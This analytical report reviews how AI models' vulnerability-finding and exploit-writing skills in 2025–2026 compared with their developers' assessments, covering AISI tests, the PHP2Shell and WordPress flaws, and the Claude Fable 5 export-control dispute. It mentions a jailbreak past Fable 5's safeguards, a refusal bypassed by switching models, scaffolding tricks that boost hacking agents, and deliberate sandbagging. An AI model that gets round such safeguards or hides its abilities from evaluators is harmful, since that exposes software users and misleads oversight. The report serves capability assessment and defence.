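GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling, did about as well on these tests as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The gap between the top two was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

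Then AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5's figure was now 3 of 10. That difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good models would split nine successes at least that unevenly more than a third of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do. Assessments before release, including AISI's own, can therefore misjudge the released model if the developer keeps training it after the tests.

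### How large was the jump?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but newer and harder tests also favour Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the 898 real vulnerabilities in *ExploitGym*, and GPT-5.5 did so for 120.

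Epoch AI also explained why many people had seen no difference between the models. Some had used results from the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared scores on tests where both models were near the maximum.

The group was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities. In April, 21 large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than those tools.

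The curl result is hard to interpret, because even a far better model can't find flaws that earlier tools have already removed. A fairer comparison would give two models the same code and the same budget. Anthropic reports a test that comes close, in which it ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes and took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. However, these are the developer's own figures, they count crashes instead of distinct flaws, and one model's runs may have cost more than the other's.

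The outsiders' experiments fit well with Epoch AI's conclusion that exploitation ability had clearly jumped while the gain in discovery was uncertain. Models on sale could often recognize the showcased flaws, at least when someone pointed them to the right code, but nobody reported using them to match Mythos Preview's exploits. By September, however, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was close behind Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's exploitation tests, as Willison (2026) noted.

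### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which it controlled more tightly. Both were in the same class as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking skills. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

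On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff, from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the order. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had never indicated that it saw Fable 5 as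 a national security threat before setting a 90-minute deadline.

They also disagreed about whether the model had done anything dangerous. The government's view was that the safeguards made it acceptable to sell a model this skilled, and that a trusted company had shown users could get around them. How innocent the requests looked mattered little on this view, because an attacker could make the same requests.

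Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, examined the findings and thought the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model to repair flaws, explain why the repairs matter and write tests to confirm they work. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Kahn (2026) reported that she agreed the safeguards had been easy to get around but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

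Both sides were partly right. A test that confirms a repair usually has to trigger the flaw in the old version of the program, which is also an attacker's first step. But building a working exploit takes much more than triggering a flaw, and Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview had been exploits. By Moussouris' account, the Amazon researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Their results therefore showed a gap in the safeguards, but not that Fable 5 would find new vulnerabilities for anyone who used it.

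Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that it now blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

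## August to December 2026: security firms, novices and attackers use released models

Fable 5 returned in July with tighter limits on security questions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still allowed a fairly wide range of security work. The firm Searchlight Cyber used Sol to search the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the firm adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for solving a mathematics problem. Searchlight told the model to work from first principles, use up to four agents and spend at least six hours looking for a way to take over a site without logging in.

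Sol found a way to run its own code on a WordPress server in just over ten hours, for about $25. It started from a place where WordPress let a visitor's text into a database command. Searchlight published the attack, known as wp2shell, on 17 July. According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, it works on a default installation of any version released since December 2025, so the model had found a fairly recent mistake in a heavily examined program.

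Running code inside WordPress does not give an attacker control of the whole machine. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a second set of steps that starts where wp2shell ends. The security firm Calif, where Ryan A. works, built this sequence in under an hour with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Ryan A. estimated that a skilled attacker would usually need a few weeks.

### Who found the PHP flaws

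WordPress is written in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October PHP's developers released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities in the language itself, which researchers had named PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both.

PHP limits how much memory a request may use. In CVE-2026-109618, the memory-limit flaw, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind if a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, and later treat the data as valid. On one common type of server, this let an attacker run code before the website's own program had started, so even a well-written website was vulnerable. In CVE-2026-109619, the stale-state flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request, which a later request could then use.

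Press accounts differ on who found the two PHP flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that Calif reported both on 11 August. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, also credited Calif with both, while the programmer Simon Willison described the security firm Wiz as the original discoverer.

| Finder | Found | Reported | Flaw | Tools named |
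|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calif | 1 August | 11 August | Memory-limit | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | not given | 11 August, with more ways to attack on 18 September | Memory-limit | not given |
| Wiz | from 19 August | 24 August | Both | Wiz Atlas, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Calif was therefore the first to find an exploitable form of the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. Wiz is the only finder credited individually with the stale-state flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* confirms that Wiz discovered both flaws independently, and *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes Wiz's exploits for each. However, Calif's *php2shell* credits both flaws jointly to Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, without specifying what each contributed.

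Neither firm is a perfect example of an outside researcher using a released model. OpenAI had invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for securing open-source software, which gives participants access to cybersecurity models that ordinary customers cannot use. OpenAI says Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, but Calif may have had fewer restrictions than a paying customer. Wiz combined two companies' models with its own tool, so its result does not show what either model could do alone. Wiz is also tied to one of those companies, Google, which agreed to buy it in 2025.

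### What the models added

People had come close to the memory-limit flaw several times. In 2004 Stefan Esser, then a leading PHP security researcher, found a critical flaw that also depended on PHP's memory limit. In 2020 a user reported that PHP failed to delete temporary files after running out of memory. In 2024 a PHP developer, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, noticed the first signs of the flaw itself.

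PHP's security team considered several repairs in 2024, but each risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Work repeatedly stalled because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, the team was short-staffed, and it made decisions by consensus. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

Calif began its audit on 30 July and did not expect to find anything critical, because AI companies and others had already searched PHP extensively with their models. But Calif's researchers knew Esser's work and asked the model questions based on it, and within days they could take over a WordPress site. They later found two better routes, which gave them reliable exploits for the two main ways of running PHP on a server.

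A person had therefore spotted the problem two years earlier, and the models' main contribution was to show that an attacker could exploit it. In the o3 case, by contrast, the model found a kernel flaw but nobody showed that it could write an exploit. Tzadik and colleagues explain that the PHP exploits had to combine several flaws and fit each target's memory layout, which required repeated testing and debugging. With the models, they could build and adapt working exploits for several programs in hours.

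However, Calif's questions were a substantial hint. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. That scan evidently did not reveal how serious the memory-limit flaw was, because the Foundation says this became clear only after the August reports. The published accounts don't show whether Sol was better than Mythos at this task or Calif asked a better question.

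The PHP and WordPress results exceed OpenAI's assessment by less than the o3 and GPT-5 results did. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and knew from Irregular's tests that it could exploit real zero-days. The results also do not refute OpenAI's view that the model could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target alone, because people chose the targets, directed the searches and, in the WordPress case, divided the attack into two parts.

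### A leak one day before the patch

The repair required major changes to PHP's engine and took two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The PHP Foundation says the memory-limit flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August. But according to Wiz's timeline, PHP did not acknowledge the firm's own reports until 21 September, four weeks after receiving them.

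The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October. On 20 October the two CVE numbers began circulating online, without technical details, and the developers brought the release forward to 21 October. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread and helped others trying to build exploits. According to the Foundation, the software supplier Chainguard also released repaired versions before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

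On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, including some Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). OpenAI drew on the episode to write a five-stage plan for handling flaws found with AI, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

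### A WeChat worm and a reporter's first CVE

In September, Calif demonstrated a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one device to another) that travelled through calls on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. It infected both iPhones and Android phones without the victim having to answer the call or touch the phone. Calif's small team of experts, working with AI, found the vulnerability and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then spent another week building the worm.

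In the announcement quoted by Willison, Calif wrote that a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. It said AI did most of the work, while its own staff decided what to attack and how to test safely. Calif doesn't name a model in the quoted passage, so the case is better evidence of how fast experts can work with AI than of what a particular released model can do.

Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, tried something much easier. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found a real vulnerability in six hours with two free models. For his target, he wanted software that people used but that thousands of experts had not already searched. One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files. Over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur in plugins.

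Otto chose WPIDE, a plugin that lets a site's administrator edit files and run code. More than 40,000 sites use it. Following the model's instructions, he searched the plugin's code for a label that marks certain requests, though he didn't yet know what the label meant. He then learned from the model about nonces, tokens that help a website check that a request came from the intended page.

He found a cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator did not intend. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of receiving his report, and it now has a CVE number. CyberScoop called the flaw critical, although an attacker would need to deceive an administrator to exploit it.

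Differences between the two tests may explain why Otto succeeded when RAND's trial found no significant benefit from AI for less skilled people. RAND's participants had to solve assigned challenges, whereas Otto could choose any plugin and needed only one flaw. He also had newer models. One reporter's success is weak evidence of how often novices would succeed, especially since a failed attempt would have made a less appealing article. But it does show that a person without programming skills can now get from choosing a target to a confirmed vulnerability.

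### GLM-5.3 and cheaper models

A company that offers free access to a model through its website can still refuse requests or close accounts, but developers lose that control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 100 exploit-writing tasks drawn at random from an internal benchmark. The hardest result to achieve was a full control-flow hijack, which lets an attacker decide what instructions a program runs next.

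GLM-5.3 achieved this in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, never did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed "a meaningful threshold". Less than six months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, anyone with enough computing power could run a model with some of the same skill.

The percentages are small, so the comparison depends on how many trials Anthropic ran. If it ran each task once, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six. Two equally good models would split ten successes at least that unevenly about three times in four, so the result would neither show that Mythos Preview was better nor rule out a large gap. GLM-5.3's four successes against an older model's zero are stronger evidence of a difference, though equally good models would split four successes that unevenly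 about one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation because both older models scored zero.

Cheaper models can also make up for lower skill with more attempts. XBOW's Albert Ziegler told CyberScoop in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that users could afford to give cheaper models more time, which sometimes let them overtake the leading ones. He said this had not worked six months earlier, because an open-source model would lose its way in a long task. XBOW's list of strong but cheaper models included GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 was still useful for other kinds of hacking even though it never achieved a hijack in Anthropic's test.

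### Three models find different flaws

Echo, a security company, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same code from three widely used open-source projects, using the same scaffold and checks for each model. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues.

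Only one model found each of 100 of those issues. Two models found another 20, and all three found just one. If an issue counts once for each model that found it, the total is

100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143

or about 48 issues per model. Someone who used only one of the models would therefore have seen, on average, 39% of the 121 issues.

The small overlap also suggests that all three models missed many issues. Suppose that each model finds any given issue with the same probability p, independently of the other two. The chance that exactly one model finds the issue is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first, and using Echo's counts, gives

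p / (1 − p) = 20 / 100, so p = 1/6

On these assumptions, the three models together would find 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, of the issues in the code. The code would then contain about 287 issues, 166 of them still undiscovered. The expected number of issues found by all three models would be 1.3, close to the one issue that all three did find.

This estimate is rough. Some issues are surely easier to find than others, which would make the true total higher. The models might also specialize in different kinds of flaw, which would reduce their overlap and make the true total lower. Echo also counted potential issues, not working exploits.

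Echo's comparison can't separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. Mitchell mentions no repeated runs, and these can disagree, as o3's did in Heelan's test. Running one model three times on the same code would show how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

A search with one model or one run is poor evidence that code is sound and a poor measure of what a model can find, since another run might uncover different flaws. Average scores can hide these differences, as they did for the four agents tested on CyberGym.

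Using several models need not cost much more than using one. Echo spent $303 on Mythos 5.1, $30 on Sol and $22 on GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models to Mythos raised the bill by 17%. Mythos had the most findings that passed Echo's checks, but Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed. Willison and a colleague used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to audit their own program, Datasette, in September, then spent almost a week on the fixes.

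The models were much less reliable at rating an issue's severity. They rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and Echo's tests confirmed 31 at High severity. For one issue, in a package with over 350 million downloads a month, GLM-5.3 rated it Critical, Mythos rated it High and Sol classified the behaviour as intentional, while Echo's tests put it at Low. Echo withheld the projects' names until their maintainers could fix the flaws, so outsiders could not yet repeat the study.

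### The developers' own searches

OpenAI and Anthropic were running larger searches than most outsiders could afford. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced in June that the company had used its models to find and repair critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. It later reported finding 948 flaws in the kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. That is about a quarter of the roughly $5,000 per flaw in DARPA's 2025 final, although the two totals may not count the same kinds of flaw.

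Anthropic studied how much agents gain by working together, using Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. According to CyberScoop, agents that worked separately on the main parts of each project found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266. The first group used 6.5 million tokens and the second used 27 million. The larger token budget alone probably does not explain the difference, because the second group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens.

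In October Anthropic also reported that a model it had not released had built attack chains, which combine several vulnerabilities into one attack. Outsiders could not test that model, so by late 2026 developers could know about skills that nobody outside could yet measure. Outsiders were still finding important flaws using models already on sale.

### Ten minutes from a fix to a probe

Open-source projects usually discuss a security fix for a few days before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found this was no longer safe. Within about ten minutes of the start of one such discussion, his website began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. He suspected automated systems were monitoring public code for hints.

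The speed suggests automation but does not prove that a language model was involved. Madhavapeddy showed that this was possible by having his own agents find flaws from slight hints. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the refusal delayed him very little.

Maintainers also received many more reports. The file-copying program rclone had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years. In August 2026 its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said that over 40 had arrived in the past month. About 75% contained something that needed attention. By comparison, 5% of reports to curl in early 2025 had described genuine vulnerabilities, which is a stricter standard. The better reports made more work for Craig-Wood because he could not dismiss them. CVE numbers also took longer to be assigned, three or four weeks instead of two or three days.

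Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Some of the duplicates may have come from several people finding the same real flaw, as Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did. The database program PostgreSQL released its yearly version two months late, which Willison attributed mainly to the number of issues people had reported with AI.

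### Attempts and proven harm

In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes it as a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them.

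Google based its judgement on the script, which had unusually thorough teaching notes, a textbook style and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. It also said that groups linked to China and North Korea had shown significant interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities, which is evidence of intent but doesn't show that any attack succeeded.

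The WordPress flaw that Searchlight found with Sol led to intrusions. Wiz saw attackers installing hidden programs on vulnerable servers to keep their access. The attackers could have worked from the published details without using a model themselves.

Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws began on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked and four days before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several researchers had confirmed successful attacks by 27 October. The security firm GreyNoise counted at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

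Another firm, Dream, made the most serious claim. It reported that a suspected Chinese group had used a PHP flaw to run commands on firewalls, then a separate Linux flaw to take full control of them, and had breached a network affiliated with the US government. Dream recovered the attackers' tools and logs, which included settings for different versions of the firewall. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described the exploit as AI-assisted and counted 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counted 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

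Attackers also stole password data and login secrets from a European government body. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported signs that they had used AI agents. In both cases, the evidence of a break-in is stronger than the evidence of what a model contributed. Neither attack shows that attackers used a model to discover a flaw themselves, since researchers had already found the PHP flaws.

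*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the mass attacks many people feared had not appeared by 27 October. But many systems will remain exposed, because PHP's developers no longer repair versions older than 8.2. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running unsupported versions when the patches came out, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

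## Why outside findings went beyond the developers' assessments

In four of the five cases below, people outside the release decision got more capability from a model than its developer had described. In the fifth, Claude Mythos Preview, the developer claimed a large capability and outsiders checked the claim. The times are approximate and run from the developer's assessment to the outsiders' result.

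| Model | What the developer had said | What others found | Time between | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023: no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities | Fang and colleagues: an agent with web search exploited 13 of 15 known flaws | 13 months | Contradicts the statement, though the model was a newer version |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind, early 2024: low accuracy at recognizing flaws, measured mostly on Gemini 1.0 | Google's Big Sleep team: a new memory flaw in SQLite | 7 months | Outside what DeepMind tested |
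| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025: below High, and limited help to a moderately skilled attacker | Heelan: a new flaw in the Linux kernel | 5 weeks | Outside what OpenAI tested |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025: about as good at hacking as o3, and below High | de Moor and Ziegler: 79% on XBOW's benchmark, up from 55% with earlier models | 8 days | Agrees with OpenAI's warning that its scores were lower bounds, but fits poorly with "as good as o3" |
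| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026: a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws | Epoch AI: seven months ahead of trend on tests that mostly measure exploitation | 9 weeks | Agrees on exploitation, unclear on discovery |

### A whole attack or a single flaw

Developers and outsiders mostly set different tasks, which explains more of the differences in the table than any other factor. OpenAI tested o3 on hacking exercises and attacks on small networks, while Heelan had it read one part of the Linux kernel. DeepMind asked its models to judge single functions, but Big Sleep's agent could explore SQLite's code and run the program.

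Judging by Heelan's success rates, the 12 attempts that OpenAI usually allowed at each hacking exercise would probably have been enough to reveal o3's skill at finding kernel flaws if the test had included a task of this kind. o3 found the first flaw in 8% of Heelan's runs, which implies a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 12 attempts. It found the second flaw in 1% of runs, which implies only an 11% chance.

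A test of a whole attack can also hide skill at the individual steps. AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps to conquer. Suppose that a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is

0.95^32 = 19%

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing every step is only 3%. Real agents should do better because they can often retry a failed step. Still, a model that scores zero on a cyber range may be good at finding and exploiting individual flaws.

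AISI gave a similar warning about Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching those systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Different tasks are a weaker explanation for GPT-5, because XBOW's benchmark resembles the web challenges in OpenAI's test. But web flaws were one of five categories in that test, and OpenAI did not publish a separate score for them. If they made up a fifth of the challenges, a gain of 24 percentage points on them alone would raise the overall score by about five points. Ordinary variation or a small decline in the other categories could hide that increase.

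### How much better set-ups add

Studies that kept the same model but changed the scaffold often found large gains, as Google's researchers did when they ran GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's tests.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a Princeton-led group, measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget. They used an existing agent with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. The agent solved 58% of 36 high-school-level challenges on a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, the researchers raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The computing cost less than $36, and the agent had no help from people or stronger models.

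Outside researchers tried five kinds of improvement. Two were more attempts and more rounds of tool use in each attempt. The third, which was the most effective, was to have the model read the record of its last failure and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. This takes only one extra request to the model per attempt, and it worked better than repeating the same instructions.

The other two improvements happen before the attack. In one, the researchers ran the agent on 54 practice challenges and trained the model on the 33 successful runs. Five passes through this small set improved results on the separate test challenges, however many attempts the agent had. Ten passes made the model's answers less varied, so it gained less from trying again. In the other, the model redesigned the order in which the agent plans, uses tools and checks its work, which also helped, but the results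 were erratic.

The 40% gain compares one attempt before the improvements with several attempts after them, so some of it comes from trying again. The challenges were also easy, and there were so few that the gain amounts to eight or nine extra solutions. Attackers who use a closed model such as o3 can't train its weights freely, but they can rewrite the instructions, which was the method that worked best.

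Wei and colleagues also checked which of the five improvements earlier assessments had covered. OpenAI's tests of o3 and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included only repeated attempts, 12 for o3 and 30 for Claude. The British and American government institutes varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds when they tested OpenAI's o1. None of these assessments tried the other three improvements. The researchers recommend that testers increase attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. This seems a reasonable minimum, since it needs no new methods.

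A tester also has to decide which failures reflect a real limit of the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, separates these from "spurious" failures, which have other causes, such as a faulty set-up. METR tested GPT-5's ability to work independently, and OpenAI summarized the tests in the model's system card. METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these failures reflected real limits.

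OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of spurious and real failures in its hacking tests, although GPT-5's tendency to stop early on the cyber ranges was an obvious possible cause of spurious ones. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* proposes a standard way to study elicitation, partly to avoid underestimating what models can do.

METR's conclusions also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. Eight days after the model's release, XBOW reported much better hacking results with it in an agent that OpenAI had not built. Such an assurance can therefore establish little about tools that other people have. XBOW's results don't make it false, because METR was testing for other risks and OpenAI could only report what it knew.

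The models might also have hidden their skills on purpose, but there is little evidence of this in the cases here. *The Elicitation Game* studies such concealment with models trained to hide an ability until the user supplies a password. METR used another model to check 789 GPT-5 runs and found no clear sign that GPT-5 was underperforming deliberately, although it sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Those runs were not hacking tests, so they don't rule out concealment in OpenAI's own results, but differences in tasks and tools are a simpler explanation.

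### More attempts and larger budgets

Developers already give their models considerable credit for rare successes. Wei and colleagues calculate pass@k from n runs, of which c succeed, with a standard formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. OpenAI ran each hacking exercise 16 times and reported pass@12. If it used the same formula, a challenge that the model solved only once in 16 runs would count as 75% solved:

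1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 455 / 1820 = 0.75

A few more runs would therefore have added little to the score for challenges that the model had solved at least once.

Some tasks need a long run, and repeated short attempts won't solve them. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped earlier would have recorded that the models couldn't solve these tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

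Differences in computing power may explain some of the gap for GPT-5. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, which uses extra computing power on each question, because it considered the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's. Palisade Research later got some of its best contest solutions from Pro. But extra computing power does not explain XBOW's gain, because its agent needed fewer steps with GPT-5 and broke into more websites in the same time.

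The money behind Project Glasswing may have made Mythos Preview look better at finding flaws than it was. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

Money also helps much more against some targets than others. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it a thousand times without consequences, whereas a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Heelan and the Big Sleep team worked on code they could download, and *CyberGym* also used downloadable code. Cyber ranges imitate live networks, where failed attempts can have lasting effects.

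OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason to expect higher risk was that models could now work for long periods (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). But he thought defenders would easily notice brute-force attacks that relied on this. That may be true of attacks on a live network, but defenders can't see an attacker searching a private copy of their software for vulnerabilities.

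### An expert chooses the target and reads the answers

Heelan's o3 result depended heavily on his own expertise. OpenAI's tests measured only what a model could do without an expert's help.

Later cases needed less human input. In the *CyberGym* search, researchers gave GPT-5 hundreds of projects and no hints, and it found 22 new flaws. At XBOW, software chose what to examine and tested the results. An expert still helped Calif with PHP in 2026, when its researchers based their questions on a 2004 flaw.

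Software can replace the expert when there is an automatic way to confirm success. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits self-improving agents because it is usually obvious whether the attacker has got into the system. But they overstate the case when they describe hacking tasks as having perfect checks, since XBOW's software accepted some false reports of cross-site scripting and no program checked o3's claims about the kernel. An expert is still important for flaws that don't cause a crash or reveal a secret.

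### Newer versions, and what "High" means

Changes to the models explain a good part of the gap for GPT-4 and Gemini, because the later results came from newer versions. They explain much less of it for o3 and GPT-5, because outsiders published their results within weeks of release.

Epoch AI found that confusion over versions also affected the debate about Mythos Preview. Comparing a developer's assessment with an outside result therefore requires knowing the exact version, which a product name may not identify.

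The outside findings did not overturn OpenAI's judgement that o3 and GPT-5 fell short of its High rating, because that rating depends on the potential for severe harm. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as o3 cannot be defended in the same way, because it was a claim about skill.

OpenAI also had some choice in how to treat uncertainty. In the GPT-5 system card, it placed the model below High for cybersecurity but treated the main reasoning model as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence for this. The biological results may have been closer to the threshold, so both decisions could be reasonable, but OpenAI did not take the same precaution for cybersecurity until February 2026.

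### Failures that nobody publishes

All five cases are well known because outsiders found something unexpected. Developers have released many other models since 2023, and nobody has counted how many of them outsiders tested without such a finding. The five cases therefore can't show how often developers underestimate a model.

Selection can produce a striking result even if each group is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 30 groups independently test a new model and each has a 5% chance of finding something worth publishing. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 79%. Readers would probably see one success and none of the failures, and might conclude that the model was much more dependable than it is.

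Some researchers do publish failures. Kran and Balesni reported that GPT-4 found none of the known flaws they tested it on, Heelan reported how many runs o3 missed the flaw in, and RAND reported that AI did not significantly help its less experienced participants. De Moor and Ziegler said that o3 disappointed them and that reasoning mode helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly. They said Grok 4 was the first model to use reasoning effectively in their agent.

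The SQLite and Linux flaws were real however many other attempts failed, and each shows that a model could find such a flaw at least once. Selective reporting of successes mainly affects claims about how often a model succeeds, how much a success costs and whether an ordinary user could repeat it.

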